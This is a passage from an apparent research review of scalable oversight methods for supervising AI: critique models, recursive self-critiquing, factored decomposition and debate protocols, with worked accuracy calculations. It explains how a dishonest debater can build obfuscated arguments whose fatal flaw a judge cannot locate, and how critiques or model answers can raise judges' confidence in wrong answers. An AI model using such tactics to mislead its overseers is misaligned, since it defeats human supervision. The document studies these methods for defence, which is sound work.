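Neither Saunders and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues had people judge a debate or a consultancy. Their main results can't be converted into judge accuracy either. That would take answers with known flaws, sound answers mixed in with them, and a final decision to accept or reject each one. If a share s of the answers is flawed, and the judge rejects a share h of the flawed answers and a share f of the sound ones, then

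accuracy = s × h + (1 − s) × (1 − f).

Suppose a reviewer rejects a misleading summary exactly when they find the intended flaw. Critiques then raise h from 0.27 to 0.45. If half the summaries are flawed and f stays the same, accuracy rises by nine percentage points. If f also rises by 18 points, the gain disappears, and if f rises by more than that, critiques reduce accuracy.

The change in f is unknown because the experiment included no summaries known to be sound. The honest human summaries can't be used to measure it, since honest writers also make mistakes. The share of model-written summaries that drew at least one complaint rose by 24 percentage points. Many of those complaints were presumably fair, so false alarms probably don't account for the whole increase. But the increase is large enough that accounting for the change in f could reverse the result.

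Both teams tried to measure accuracy, with disappointing results. Saunders and colleagues first asked people to choose the better of two summaries, and planned to use the combined judgment of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written critiques produced a small one that could have been noise. The team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling to show an effect, and moved on to flaw-finding, where they expected help to be easiest to measure. So the best-known result for critiques has the same weakness as those for debate, in that researchers chose the task partly because the method was likely to show an effect there.

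McAleese and colleagues tried something much closer to a debate experiment. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Showing them a critique of each solution made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had to sample many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people, whereas the critic had one attempt at each and was an early version without the search procedure. A current critic might well do better, but the 2024 result gives no reason to assume that catching more bugs leads to better verdicts.

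Saunders and colleagues also tested a version of their two-step debate without people. A model had to pick the honest summary over the misleading one, using only its estimate of how helpful the best critique of each was. The model did better when it directly estimated whether a summary had a flaw, no matter how many critiques the debate version could choose from. They concluded that simple two-step debate would probably do worse than ordinary RLHF on this task, though they thought larger models or harder tasks might change that.

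A controlled experiment shows how poorly a flaw count can measure what it is supposed to measure. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in twelve small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a ChatGPT review, and a third starting from a review that named every planted problem and that they believed was also machine-written.

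Developers who started from ChatGPT's review listed 11.8 problems on average, about half again as many as the 7.7 listed by those who started from nothing. Saunders and colleagues found a similar increase. But both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. The extra problems in ChatGPT's reviews were less serious on average, and the developers saved no time. ChatGPT had named 42% of the planted problems, and developers mostly stayed near the lines it had flagged. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after people have written their own.

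The developers who received a complete list of the planted problems kept nearly all of them, so critiques can help when the critic is good enough. But because every problem on the list was real, the experiment couldn't test whether people would have rejected false ones.

Counting a model's comments has the same drawback. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements human reviewers had asked for. It also raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful.

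### Newer studies of people with AI help

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 have the controls and verdicts that the OpenAI experiments lacked, but they don't test people reading critiques. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had AI reviewers accept or reject 90 code changes to Django, a web framework. The researchers classed 55 of the changes as wrong and 35 as correct. At high effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the wrong changes and rejected two of the correct ones. The average of its success rates on the two groups was 74%.

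Even here, the correct answers are open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. No one made a decision after reading the reviews, so the study can't show whether the critiques would have improved anyone's judgment.

*EduPanel* (2026) did use human judges. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If half the ratings were wrong, these rates would give an accuracy of 67%. The experts had no critic to help them, so the study shows how to score such an experiment but doesn't measure what a critique would add.

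Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people with and without AI help. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers with a short rationale for each. Three-person committees were about as accurate with this help (61.7%) as without it (62.5%), but on questions the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another condition, overall accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell by about as much as in the first. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect, and neither kind of help was a critique. But a critic that shares the blind spots of the model it reviews could cause the same problem by making people more confident in the model's wrong answers.

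In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing legal filings gained more from the AI's correct recommendations than they lost by following its wrong ones.

The largest test of AI feedback on people's judgments is *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), a randomised trial in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 peer reviews at the ICLR machine-learning conference. According to the summary in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer and which assessors judged more informative. These results don't show whether the reviewers became better at telling good papers from bad ones.

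Critiques may also make judges agree without making them right. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper based on one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper are weak evidence, and there is no correct score to compare them with.

The table shows which pieces each of the main experiments had:

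| Experiment | Known flaws | Sound answers as controls | Final verdict | People reading critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, misleading summaries | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| McAleese and colleagues, inserted bugs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| McAleese and colleagues, contest programs | Wrong solutions, identified by tests | Yes | Choice between two | Yes |
| Tufano and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
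| *EduPanel* | Yes | Yes | Agreement score | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Accept or reject | No |

Only the contest-program experiment has nearly everything a comparison with debate would need, and McAleese and colleagues reported it in an appendix as a negative result. Repeating it with a current critic would be a sensible first step. Researchers could also adapt datasets of annotated errors such as *FindTheFlaws* (2025), if they included sound answers and asked the judges for a verdict.

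## Critiques of critiques, judged by people

The reviewers in OpenAI's critique experiments listed flaws, which are hard to compare with the choices debate judges make. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* by having every critic answer the original question.

RLHF relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In the same way, checking a critique may be easier than writing one, and checking a critique of that critique may be easier still. Wen and colleagues give the example of a complex mathematical proof, which is hard to review in full, but someone who reads a critique of it already knows which steps matter. If the pattern continued, people who couldn't follow a model's work could still supervise it by judging critiques at a high enough level.

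### How the chain works

Two people answer the same multiple-choice question separately, each giving their reasoning. A critic reads both responses, compares them and chooses an answer, and a second critic does the same independently. Another person then reads the responses and both critiques, and answers the question again. This last step is a second-order critique. In symbols, with Q for the question, T for the written reasoning and A for the answer:

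- **Response:** R(Q) → (T⁰, A⁰)
- **Critique:** C¹(Q, R₁, R₂) → (T¹, A¹)
- **Second-order critique:** C²(Q, R₁, R₂, C¹₁, C¹₂) → (T², A²)

A third-order critique adds two second-order critiques to the pile. Whoever writes the last critique is the judge.

The guidelines for participants include an example from a Chinese reading test, in which the task is to pick which of four options does not show the value of passing on traditional crafts. One response picks the option about farm tools. The other picks the one about medical pottery, because the passage mentions only pottery for the kitchen. Both critics side with the second response. The guidelines present as good work a second-order critique whose writer finds one critic's argument about the farm tools weak, but accepts the answer because the pottery option is plainly right. The writer decided this by looking at the question again, so even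 writing a second-order critique partly involves answering the question afresh.

Every level ends in an answer, so all of them can be scored by ordinary accuracy. But accuracy measures only the answer, so a critic who reaches the right option through bad objections still gets full marks.

### Thirty-two people and five exams

The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time as data annotators. They did five tasks of 64 questions each: English reading from a university test that few of them had passed, mathematics and Chinese reading at school-leaving level, and figure puzzles and general reasoning from China's civil service exam. Everyone worked at every level, with no reference works and a limit of about 20 minutes per question.

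| Task | One response | One critique | One second-order critique | Vote of five responses | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.11% | 58.13% | 60.94% | 55.80% | 60.78% |
| Mathematics | 66.29% | 82.50% | 90.62% | 81.81% | 86.61% |
| Chinese reading | 71.56% | 78.65% | 84.38% | 79.69% | 84.38% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.00% | 75.00% | 79.69% | 78.12% | 77.08% |
| Civil service questions | 69.69% | 84.38% | 85.94% | 83.59% | 84.90% |

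Accuracy rises from response to critique to second-order critique on every task. But a second-order critique takes five pieces of work, counting two responses, two critiques and the final judgment. The most common answer among five people working separately also tends to be more accurate than one person's answer, because wrong answers are spread over several options and right answers are all the same. Wen and colleagues therefore compare each second-order critique with a majority vote that takes the same effort, either of five responses or of three critiques of the same two responses.

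The comparison assumes that each piece of work takes equal effort, and the recorded times roughly support this. In mathematics, the average times add up to about 74 minutes for the chain and 73 for five responses. In Chinese reading, the chain took less time, at 74 minutes compared with 89 for five responses.

Voting explains much of the improvement in mathematics. A second-order critique beat a single response by 24 percentage points, but it beat a vote among five responses by only 9 points (90.62% against 81.81%) and a vote among three critiques by 4 points.

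On four of the five tasks, the second-order critique led the better of the two votes by about one question or less, with one question out of 64 worth about 1.6 percentage points. On the civil service questions, second-order critiques reached 85.94% and the vote of five responses reached 83.59%. In Chinese reading, the vote of three critiques scored the same as the second-order critique.

Even the mathematics figure comes from 58 right answers out of 64, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 96%. Second-order critiques beat the vote of responses on all five tasks, so they probably have a real advantage over simply asking more people. There is much weaker evidence that a second round of critique beats adding more first-order critiques.

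The second-order critics did more than count the answers in front of them. Choosing the most common answer among the two responses and two critiques, with ties broken at random, gives 81.25% accuracy in mathematics and 82.81% on the civil service questions. The critics beat this baseline by five or six questions in mathematics, but by only two on the civil service questions.

Wen and colleagues also tested third-order critiques in mathematics and English reading. Accuracy was 93.75% in mathematics and 67.19% in English, which is two and four more questions right, respectively, than at the second order. The best voting results with the same effort, now seven pieces of work, were 91.15% and 63.28%.

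Wen and colleagues conclude that critique gets easier at each level because accuracy and confidence rose and times mostly fell. This interpretation is generous, because people at higher levels could draw on more of other people's work, which would make almost any task quicker and more accurate. A cleaner test would ask people whether a particular critique is valid, and compare how well they do with how well they criticise a response.

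These judges also weren't weak in the sense that matters for oversight, because they had written the responses, they could read the passages, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

### When a model writes the chain

A second study came closer to real oversight. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the responses and all the lower-level critiques, and people wrote only the last one. The questions were harder and came from the final multiple-choice problems in school mathematics exams and the reading section of a test for English majors. People working alone correctly answered 43.75% of the mathematics questions and 34.38% of the English questions.

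| Questions and model | Model's responses | Person's critique | Person's second-order critique | Person's third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.09% | 53.12% | 56.25% | 54.69% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.28% | 68.75% | 70.31% | 65.62% |
| English, 7B | 52.34% | 59.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% |
| English, 72B | 65.62% | 67.19% | 64.06% | 71.88% |

People did much better when they reviewed the models' work than when they answered alone, but accuracy no longer rose steadily with each level. In three of the four rows, accuracy was lower with third-order critiques than with second-order ones. In the fourth, it dipped at the second order and was highest at the third. These differences are one to five questions, so they could easily be noise, but so could a rise of the same size.

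Wen and colleagues report that people were consistently more accurate than the model outputs they reviewed, which was true in ten of twelve comparisons. On the English questions, people who reviewed the larger model's critiques scored 64.06%, while the critiques scored 65.62%. People who reviewed the smaller model's second-order critiques also scored slightly lower than those critiques.

This study has two bigger problems. Its results include no effort-matched vote, so a vote among several of the model's own answers might have done as well as the person. Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because its outputs would be too uniform to test the method. That is understandable, but questions the model always gets wrong are the hardest for a human overseer, who has no correct response to find. A person could also have beaten both the model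 and their own unaided score in this study by answering the questions they understood and copying the model on the rest. Copying would not help on questions the model always gets wrong.

### Models judging models

Further levels of critique added little when only models were involved. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 31.69% for responses to 34.56% for critiques, then to 35.19% and 35.89% for second-order and third-order critiques. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the first critique raised accuracy from 25.73% to 39.57%, but the next two levels were slightly worse than the first.

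A breakdown by what the critic had read helps to explain this:

| Responses given to the critic | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

Qwen almost always accepted the answer when both responses were right, and almost never found the right answer when both were wrong. When only one was right, it found the correct answer little more than half the time. Gemma was more independent, but it rejected the right answer in over a third of the cases where both responses had it. A chain of such critics mostly repeats whatever the first two responses agreed on. Wen and colleagues suspect the models were poor at spotting critical errors because their training data contained few critiques.

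*RefCritic* (2025) supports the same conclusion. On problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, strong models gained little over majority voting when they criticised their own solutions, and sometimes lost accuracy. But a 14-billion-parameter model trained as a critic improved the results of QwQ, a larger reasoning model, by 1.5% over a vote of 32 samples. So a separate, trained critic may help more than self-critique.

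The most encouraging result from models comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues on training signals. One model answered mathematics problems and criticised its own work to a chosen level, and a second model wrote the final critique. They used the final critiques to train a reward model, then had it pick the best of N answers. They scored the reward model by dividing its accuracy by the share of questions on which at least one of the N answers was right. If a right answer was available on 80% of questions and the reward model picked one on 60%, the score would be 0.75.

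Higher-order critiques generally gave better scores when the supervised model was larger than its 7-billion-parameter critic. Direct critique worked better when the critic was the stronger model, perhaps because the weaker model's comments on itself misled the critic. Oversight is meant for cases where a weak critic supervises a strong model, so the first result counts in favour of higher-order critiques. However, all of these models are far behind current ones, and a modern critic might behave quite differently.

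### Comparing the chain with debate and decomposition

Wen and colleagues distinguish their method, a chain of critiques, from debate and task decomposition. Debate is zero-sum, so one side has to win, whereas a critic in the chain can reject both responses and argue for a third answer. They liken decomposition to a breadth-first search. It covers many parts of a problem, and checking every part can take a lot of work. The chain is meant to be depth-first, following one line of dispute without having to solve the parts nobody disputes.

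The usual debate experiments require the judge to name a winner, as does the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, but proposer–critic debate, the format in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, does not. Being allowed to reject both sides helps only if the judge can tell when to do it, and Qwen's 1.1% suggests that Qwen couldn't. The human results don't separate the cases in which both responses were wrong, so they can't show whether people used the option better.

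Unlike the chain of critiques, debate has a participant who gains by exposing the other side's mistakes. In the human study, the guidelines asked critics to be objective, and they had no incentive not to be. In self-critique, one model writes both the responses and the critiques, so when it misses a mistake, the judge may have no disagreement to examine. Neither human study tested a model trying to deceive its judge.

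The chain of critiques goes depth-first, unlike decomposition but like debate, where Irving and colleagues also expected good debaters to pursue a single line of argument. In these experiments, though, the chain didn't narrow much. Under the guidelines, critics were to concentrate on errors that affect the answer, but the next critic didn't have to stick to the disputed step. Each level adds two more texts, so a third-order critic has six to read besides the question. That is manageable for an exam question, but with a long design document, and responses and critiques of similar length, the judge could have more to read than if they had checked the document directly.

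Wen and colleagues included neither a debate condition nor a decomposition condition, so we can't tell from their results how the chain compares with either. A debate condition would have been easy to add. When two responses disagreed, each writer could have replied to the other, and these replies would have replaced the two critiques. The two responses, two replies and the judge's decision would still have made five pieces of work, scored on the same questions by the same measure. Comparing the two conditions would have shown whether a disagreement is better examined by the people who started it or by newcomers with no side to defend.

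## Splitting a question into parts

Factored decomposition gives each reader only a small part of the problem, so each has less to read, whereas a chain of critiques gets longer with each new reader. Researchers have tried factored decomposition on film reviews, novels, quiz questions and mathematical proofs. In the experiment closest to the debate studies, people decided whether claims were true, but no AI took part.

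### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research non-profit Ought ran that experiment and described it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An employee read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims that were each supported by short quotations from the review. A second person who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

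A debate judge would have read all of this, but each of Ought's participants saw only one step. Some saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and gave a probability that it was true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and were told to assume that the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought counted a step as valid if a chosen percentile of their probabilities passed a threshold, and accepted the claim only if every step was valid.

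| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations, one step each | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the data. The first row, where people saw only the claim and were guessing, gives an idea of the size of this effect. They got 20 of 51 right when they had to choose between true and false, but the best settings turned their guesses into 55% accuracy. For the trees with subclaims, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave 59% accuracy, and the median with a threshold of 75% gave 55%.

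The settings mattered so much because participants disagreed widely about the same step. The best result for trees with subclaims used the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest probability anyone gave. Each tree received about 32 judgments, so one sceptical participant could cause a true claim to be rejected. But participants tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false.

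With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, participants had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement, and this gap could not be shown with a quotation.

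Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which he meant that they were immature adults. Their age was clear from details scattered through the review, but not from any short quotation. Ought thought that larger trees and rebuttals in the critic's own words would help. It also warned that its staff had picked claims that suited small trees, so the results may not carry over to other claims.

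### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used decomposition to train GPT-3 models to summarise whole novels. The novels averaged more than 100,000 words, which made summaries of them very slow for people to check. An algorithm cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book.

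The model learned from people's choices between pairs of summaries of the same short input. Having people read whole books instead would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of training data. They judged each summary only against its direct input, which above the bottom level consisted of the model's own earlier summaries, so nobody checking a higher level could have noticed if the model had left out a murder at the bottom.

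For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than human-written ones. Ratings for whole books were lower than those for any of the separate steps, because errors built up from level to level.

Some of those errors came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. It is clear from the chapter that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person checking that summary against the same passage could easily have approved it. Wu and colleagues also point to mysteries, where an early detail becomes important only later, and to feelings that build up through hints too minor to appear in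 any chapter summary.

The study shows that people can train a model by checking small pieces of its work. The people who rated the whole-book summaries had read the books, so the study doesn't show how well people can judge the finished product by checking pieces.

### Models that split their own questions

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted to make a model's reasoning easier to check. Models often answer better after writing out their reasoning step by step, a technique called chain of thought, but the written steps may not be faithful. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* compared chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition.

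In factored decomposition, the model first wrote a list of subquestions. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, it wrote separate subquestions about when each band formed. It then answered each subquestion in a fresh context that left out the original question, and could revise the list as answers came in. Finally, it read all the subquestions and answers and chose an option. In the other version, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in one continuous text that included the original question.

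The model used the same base model as Claude 1.3 and answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured the faithfulness of its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, planting a mistake in it, and having the user suggest a wrong answer. In the second column below, a higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach its usual answer.

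| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity to cut-off reasoning | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only, no written reasoning | 79.7% | – | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

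The last two rows differ mainly in whether the model answered the subquestions separately. Answering them separately lowered accuracy by about four points, partly because some subquestions made no sense without the original question. It also protected the model from the user's suggestion, because the copies that answered the subquestions usually did not see it.

Sensitivity to planted mistakes is useful only if someone checks the steps. A model that relies on its written steps will also follow a bad step to a wrong answer, so the same 33.6% could count as a weakness in an unsupervised system. In this experiment, the model split the question, answered the parts and combined them without anyone checking its steps. Current models are so much stronger that the exact trade-off is probably out of date, though a separate context should still hide a misleading suggestion from whoever answers the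 subquestion.

### Checking model output piece by piece

Recent work has used decomposition more for checking claims and proofs than for answering questions, usually with models as the checkers. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) asked why fact-checking studies disagree about whether splitting a claim helps. They split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims and had a model judge the rumours. In one version, the model saw all the evidence again after every subclaim, while in another it saw only the sentences relevant to that subclaim.

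Splitting improved the verdicts significantly only when each subclaim came with its own matched sentences. Repeating all the evidence for each subclaim didn't help and often made the verdicts worse, both on this dataset and on two others. However, people had done much of the checking before the model started, because they had chosen the matched sentences by hand as the fewest that justified their own label for the subclaim.

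Akhter and colleagues also found that when the labels on subclaims were wrong, "unverified" labels did less damage to the final verdict than confident mistakes. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the benefit of splitting depends on the length of the text and the strength of the checking model, so a result from one setup is weak evidence about another.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a checker for mathematical proofs that reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. Of the methods tested, this was the most efficient and had the highest peak performance. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also splits a solution repeatedly, but gives the model the full problem and solution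 every time, along with the part to concentrate on. It aims to maximize the chance that, when a solution is wrong, the list of proposed errors includes at least one serious error.

Both methods keep a view of the whole, which strict factored decomposition gives up. The system in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reviews the sections of a proof separately and then reviews the assembled proof, because sections that each look plausible can still fail together. One section may use another's result under the wrong assumptions, or the proof may omit a case, and a single fatal defect is enough to reject it.

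That rule makes false alarms a serious problem. In a successful run described in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), the checker marked a step as flawed, rechecked it and withdrew the objection. If it had rejected the proof at the first alarm, it would have been wrong.

### One path through the tree, or every leaf

Decomposition and debate can work on the same tree of claims. Suppose a claim depends on q subclaims, each of those depends on q more, and so on for d levels. The bottom level has q^d simple claims, called leaves, which a judge can check directly. Full decomposition checks every leaf. In a debate, one side defends the claim by laying out its subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, and they repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach a single leaf for the judge to settle.

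With q = 3 and d = 2, there are nine leaves. Suppose the claim is true only if all nine are, and the judge gets each leaf right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. If the judge checks every leaf, they accept a true claim with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%. They accept a claim with one false leaf only if they miss that leaf and get the other eight right, so they reject it with probability 1 − 0.05 × 0.95⁸, or 97%.

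In the debate, the judge checks only the leaf that the opponent chooses. A true claim survives 95% of the time. Whether a false claim is rejected depends on whether the opponent can find the false leaf. If the opponent finds it half the time and otherwise disputes a true one, the judge rejects the claim 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05).

| Method | Leaves judged | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy if half the claims are true |
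|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every leaf | 9 | 63% | 97% | 80% |
| Debate, opponent always finds the false leaf | 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Debate, opponent finds it half the time | 1 | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Debate, opponent picks a leaf at random | 1 | 95% | 15% | 55% |

With these numbers, debate is more accurate if the opponent finds the false leaf more than about two-thirds of the time. The opponent has to find it more often than that if accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one.

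Checking every leaf can reject many true claims, as Ought found when a rule that required every step to pass accepted fewer than half of them. To accept a true claim 95% of the time, the judge in this example would have to get each leaf right 99.4% of the time. Having three judges vote on each leaf would take 27 judgments and accept 94% of true claims, but only if the judges made their mistakes independently. When Ought's method accepted a false claim under the 25th-percentile rule, roughly three-quarters or more of the participants had thought each step was probably valid, so they were making the same mistakes. For a related reason, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on two separate rates, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

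The example also omits the steps between levels. Nine true leaves don't help if the subclaims don't support the claim above them, as with the film banned in China.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent may find the flaw less than half the time. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people on physics questions, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

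A debater can make such an argument with a simple method. The debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim with a further subclaim chosen the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon contains false claims, but the debater doesn't know which ones they are.

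Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and a debater says it is prime. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and says of each one that it contains no factor. Both sides can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so they know that at least one of these statements is false. The honest opponent can only guess which, because finding out would mean factoring the number, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time.

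The judge can't distrust every long argument whose critic says it has a flaw but can't name it, because a dishonest critic can say this about a correct argument too. In the factoring example, the honest side might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exist. Barnes and Christiano saw no comparable sign in the physics arguments that a flaw would be hard to find. They also found that honest arguments could run to dozens of steps, and that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident at the leaves for the honest side to win.

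The problem affects decomposition too, because an argument may have far too many leaves to check. With q = 3 and d = 10 there are 59,049, and an opponent choosing at random would almost never hit the false one. The debaters also can't always write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short for an AI but impossibly long in a form that people can judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one, so the argument must either be small or fail only when many of its parts are false. Their evidence was a collection of worked examples, and they did not measure a failure rate.

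### Letting the opponent be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, changes what the opponent has to do. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then show that his probabilities are wrong.

Each round goes as follows:

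1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and lists the subclaims that settle it.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The protocol works out what those probabilities imply for the current claim. If Bob has been inconsistent in the direction Alice named, she gains points and he loses them. If the discrepancy goes the other way, she loses points.
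4. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities. Later rounds are worth more, so if Bob lies early, an honest Alice can make up her losses when he contradicts himself or when the human judges the last round.

Alice gains very little by hiding a flaw that even she can't find. In the nine-leaf tree, Bob can give each of the three main branches a one-in-three chance of being false, and each leaf a one-in-nine chance. Since Alice doesn't know which leaf is false, she will usually choose a sound one, where Bob's estimate is off by only a ninth.

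The drawback is that Bob can also attack a good argument by casting a little doubt on everything. The protocol therefore works only for honest arguments that can withstand some doubt, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are. If a claim instead requires all q subclaims to hold, one false subclaim is enough to overturn it, so ρ = q.

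Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things. An honest Alice with a stable argument, and the ability to answer every subclaim in it, can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff at or below

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be made small by giving Bob more computation. Being right is then the only way for Alice to do well. An unstable argument costs usefulness but not safety, because the protocol may reject a true claim but still doesn't reward a false one.

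The second result proves that a suitable Bob exists without showing how to train one. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it in practice. The bound on his size also grows as 2^(3q), which limits the result to small q. The main theorem in the original preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake for the 2026 version.

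Those three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler successor. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice answers yes or no to every subclaim. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to it.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most don't. At least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so checking one of them at random exposes the error at least a quarter of the time. If she had said 50 of 99, a single misreported paper would change the result, and Bob could reject the argument as too fragile. Over d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over two levels and ρ = 4, that probability is at least 1/16,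 so 47 runs would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time, while checking every leaf would take 9,801 judgments.

Like the theorem, that calculation treats the judge's answer at a leaf as the truth. If the judge had a 5% error rate, the errors were independent, and one lost run were enough to reject a claim, a true claim would survive all 47 runs only about 9% of the time. Allowing a few losses would help, but would take more runs.

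The new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. But Li and colleagues also proved that if debaters can learn about the leaves only by asking for human judgments, no protocol can work with substantially fewer than ρ^d judgments. In the nine-leaf tree, where every leaf must hold, ρ^d = 9. Being right 95% of the time would take nine judgments even from a perfect judge, so debate has no advantage over checking every leaf unless the opponent already knows where the flaw is. For mathematical proofs, where one bad step invalidates the whole proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for proofs that a computer can check.

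All these guarantees are theorems, like the older results linking debate to complexity classes. Neither paper tested its protocol on a model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave testing as an open problem and suggest starting with unequal roles for the two debaters and explicit probabilities for each step.

### Where the judge would go

A debate experiment starts with candidate answers and ends with a judge's decision about them. The decomposition experiments divided up the work quite differently:

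| Experiment | Who splits the task | Who handles the parts | Who combines them | What the researchers scored |
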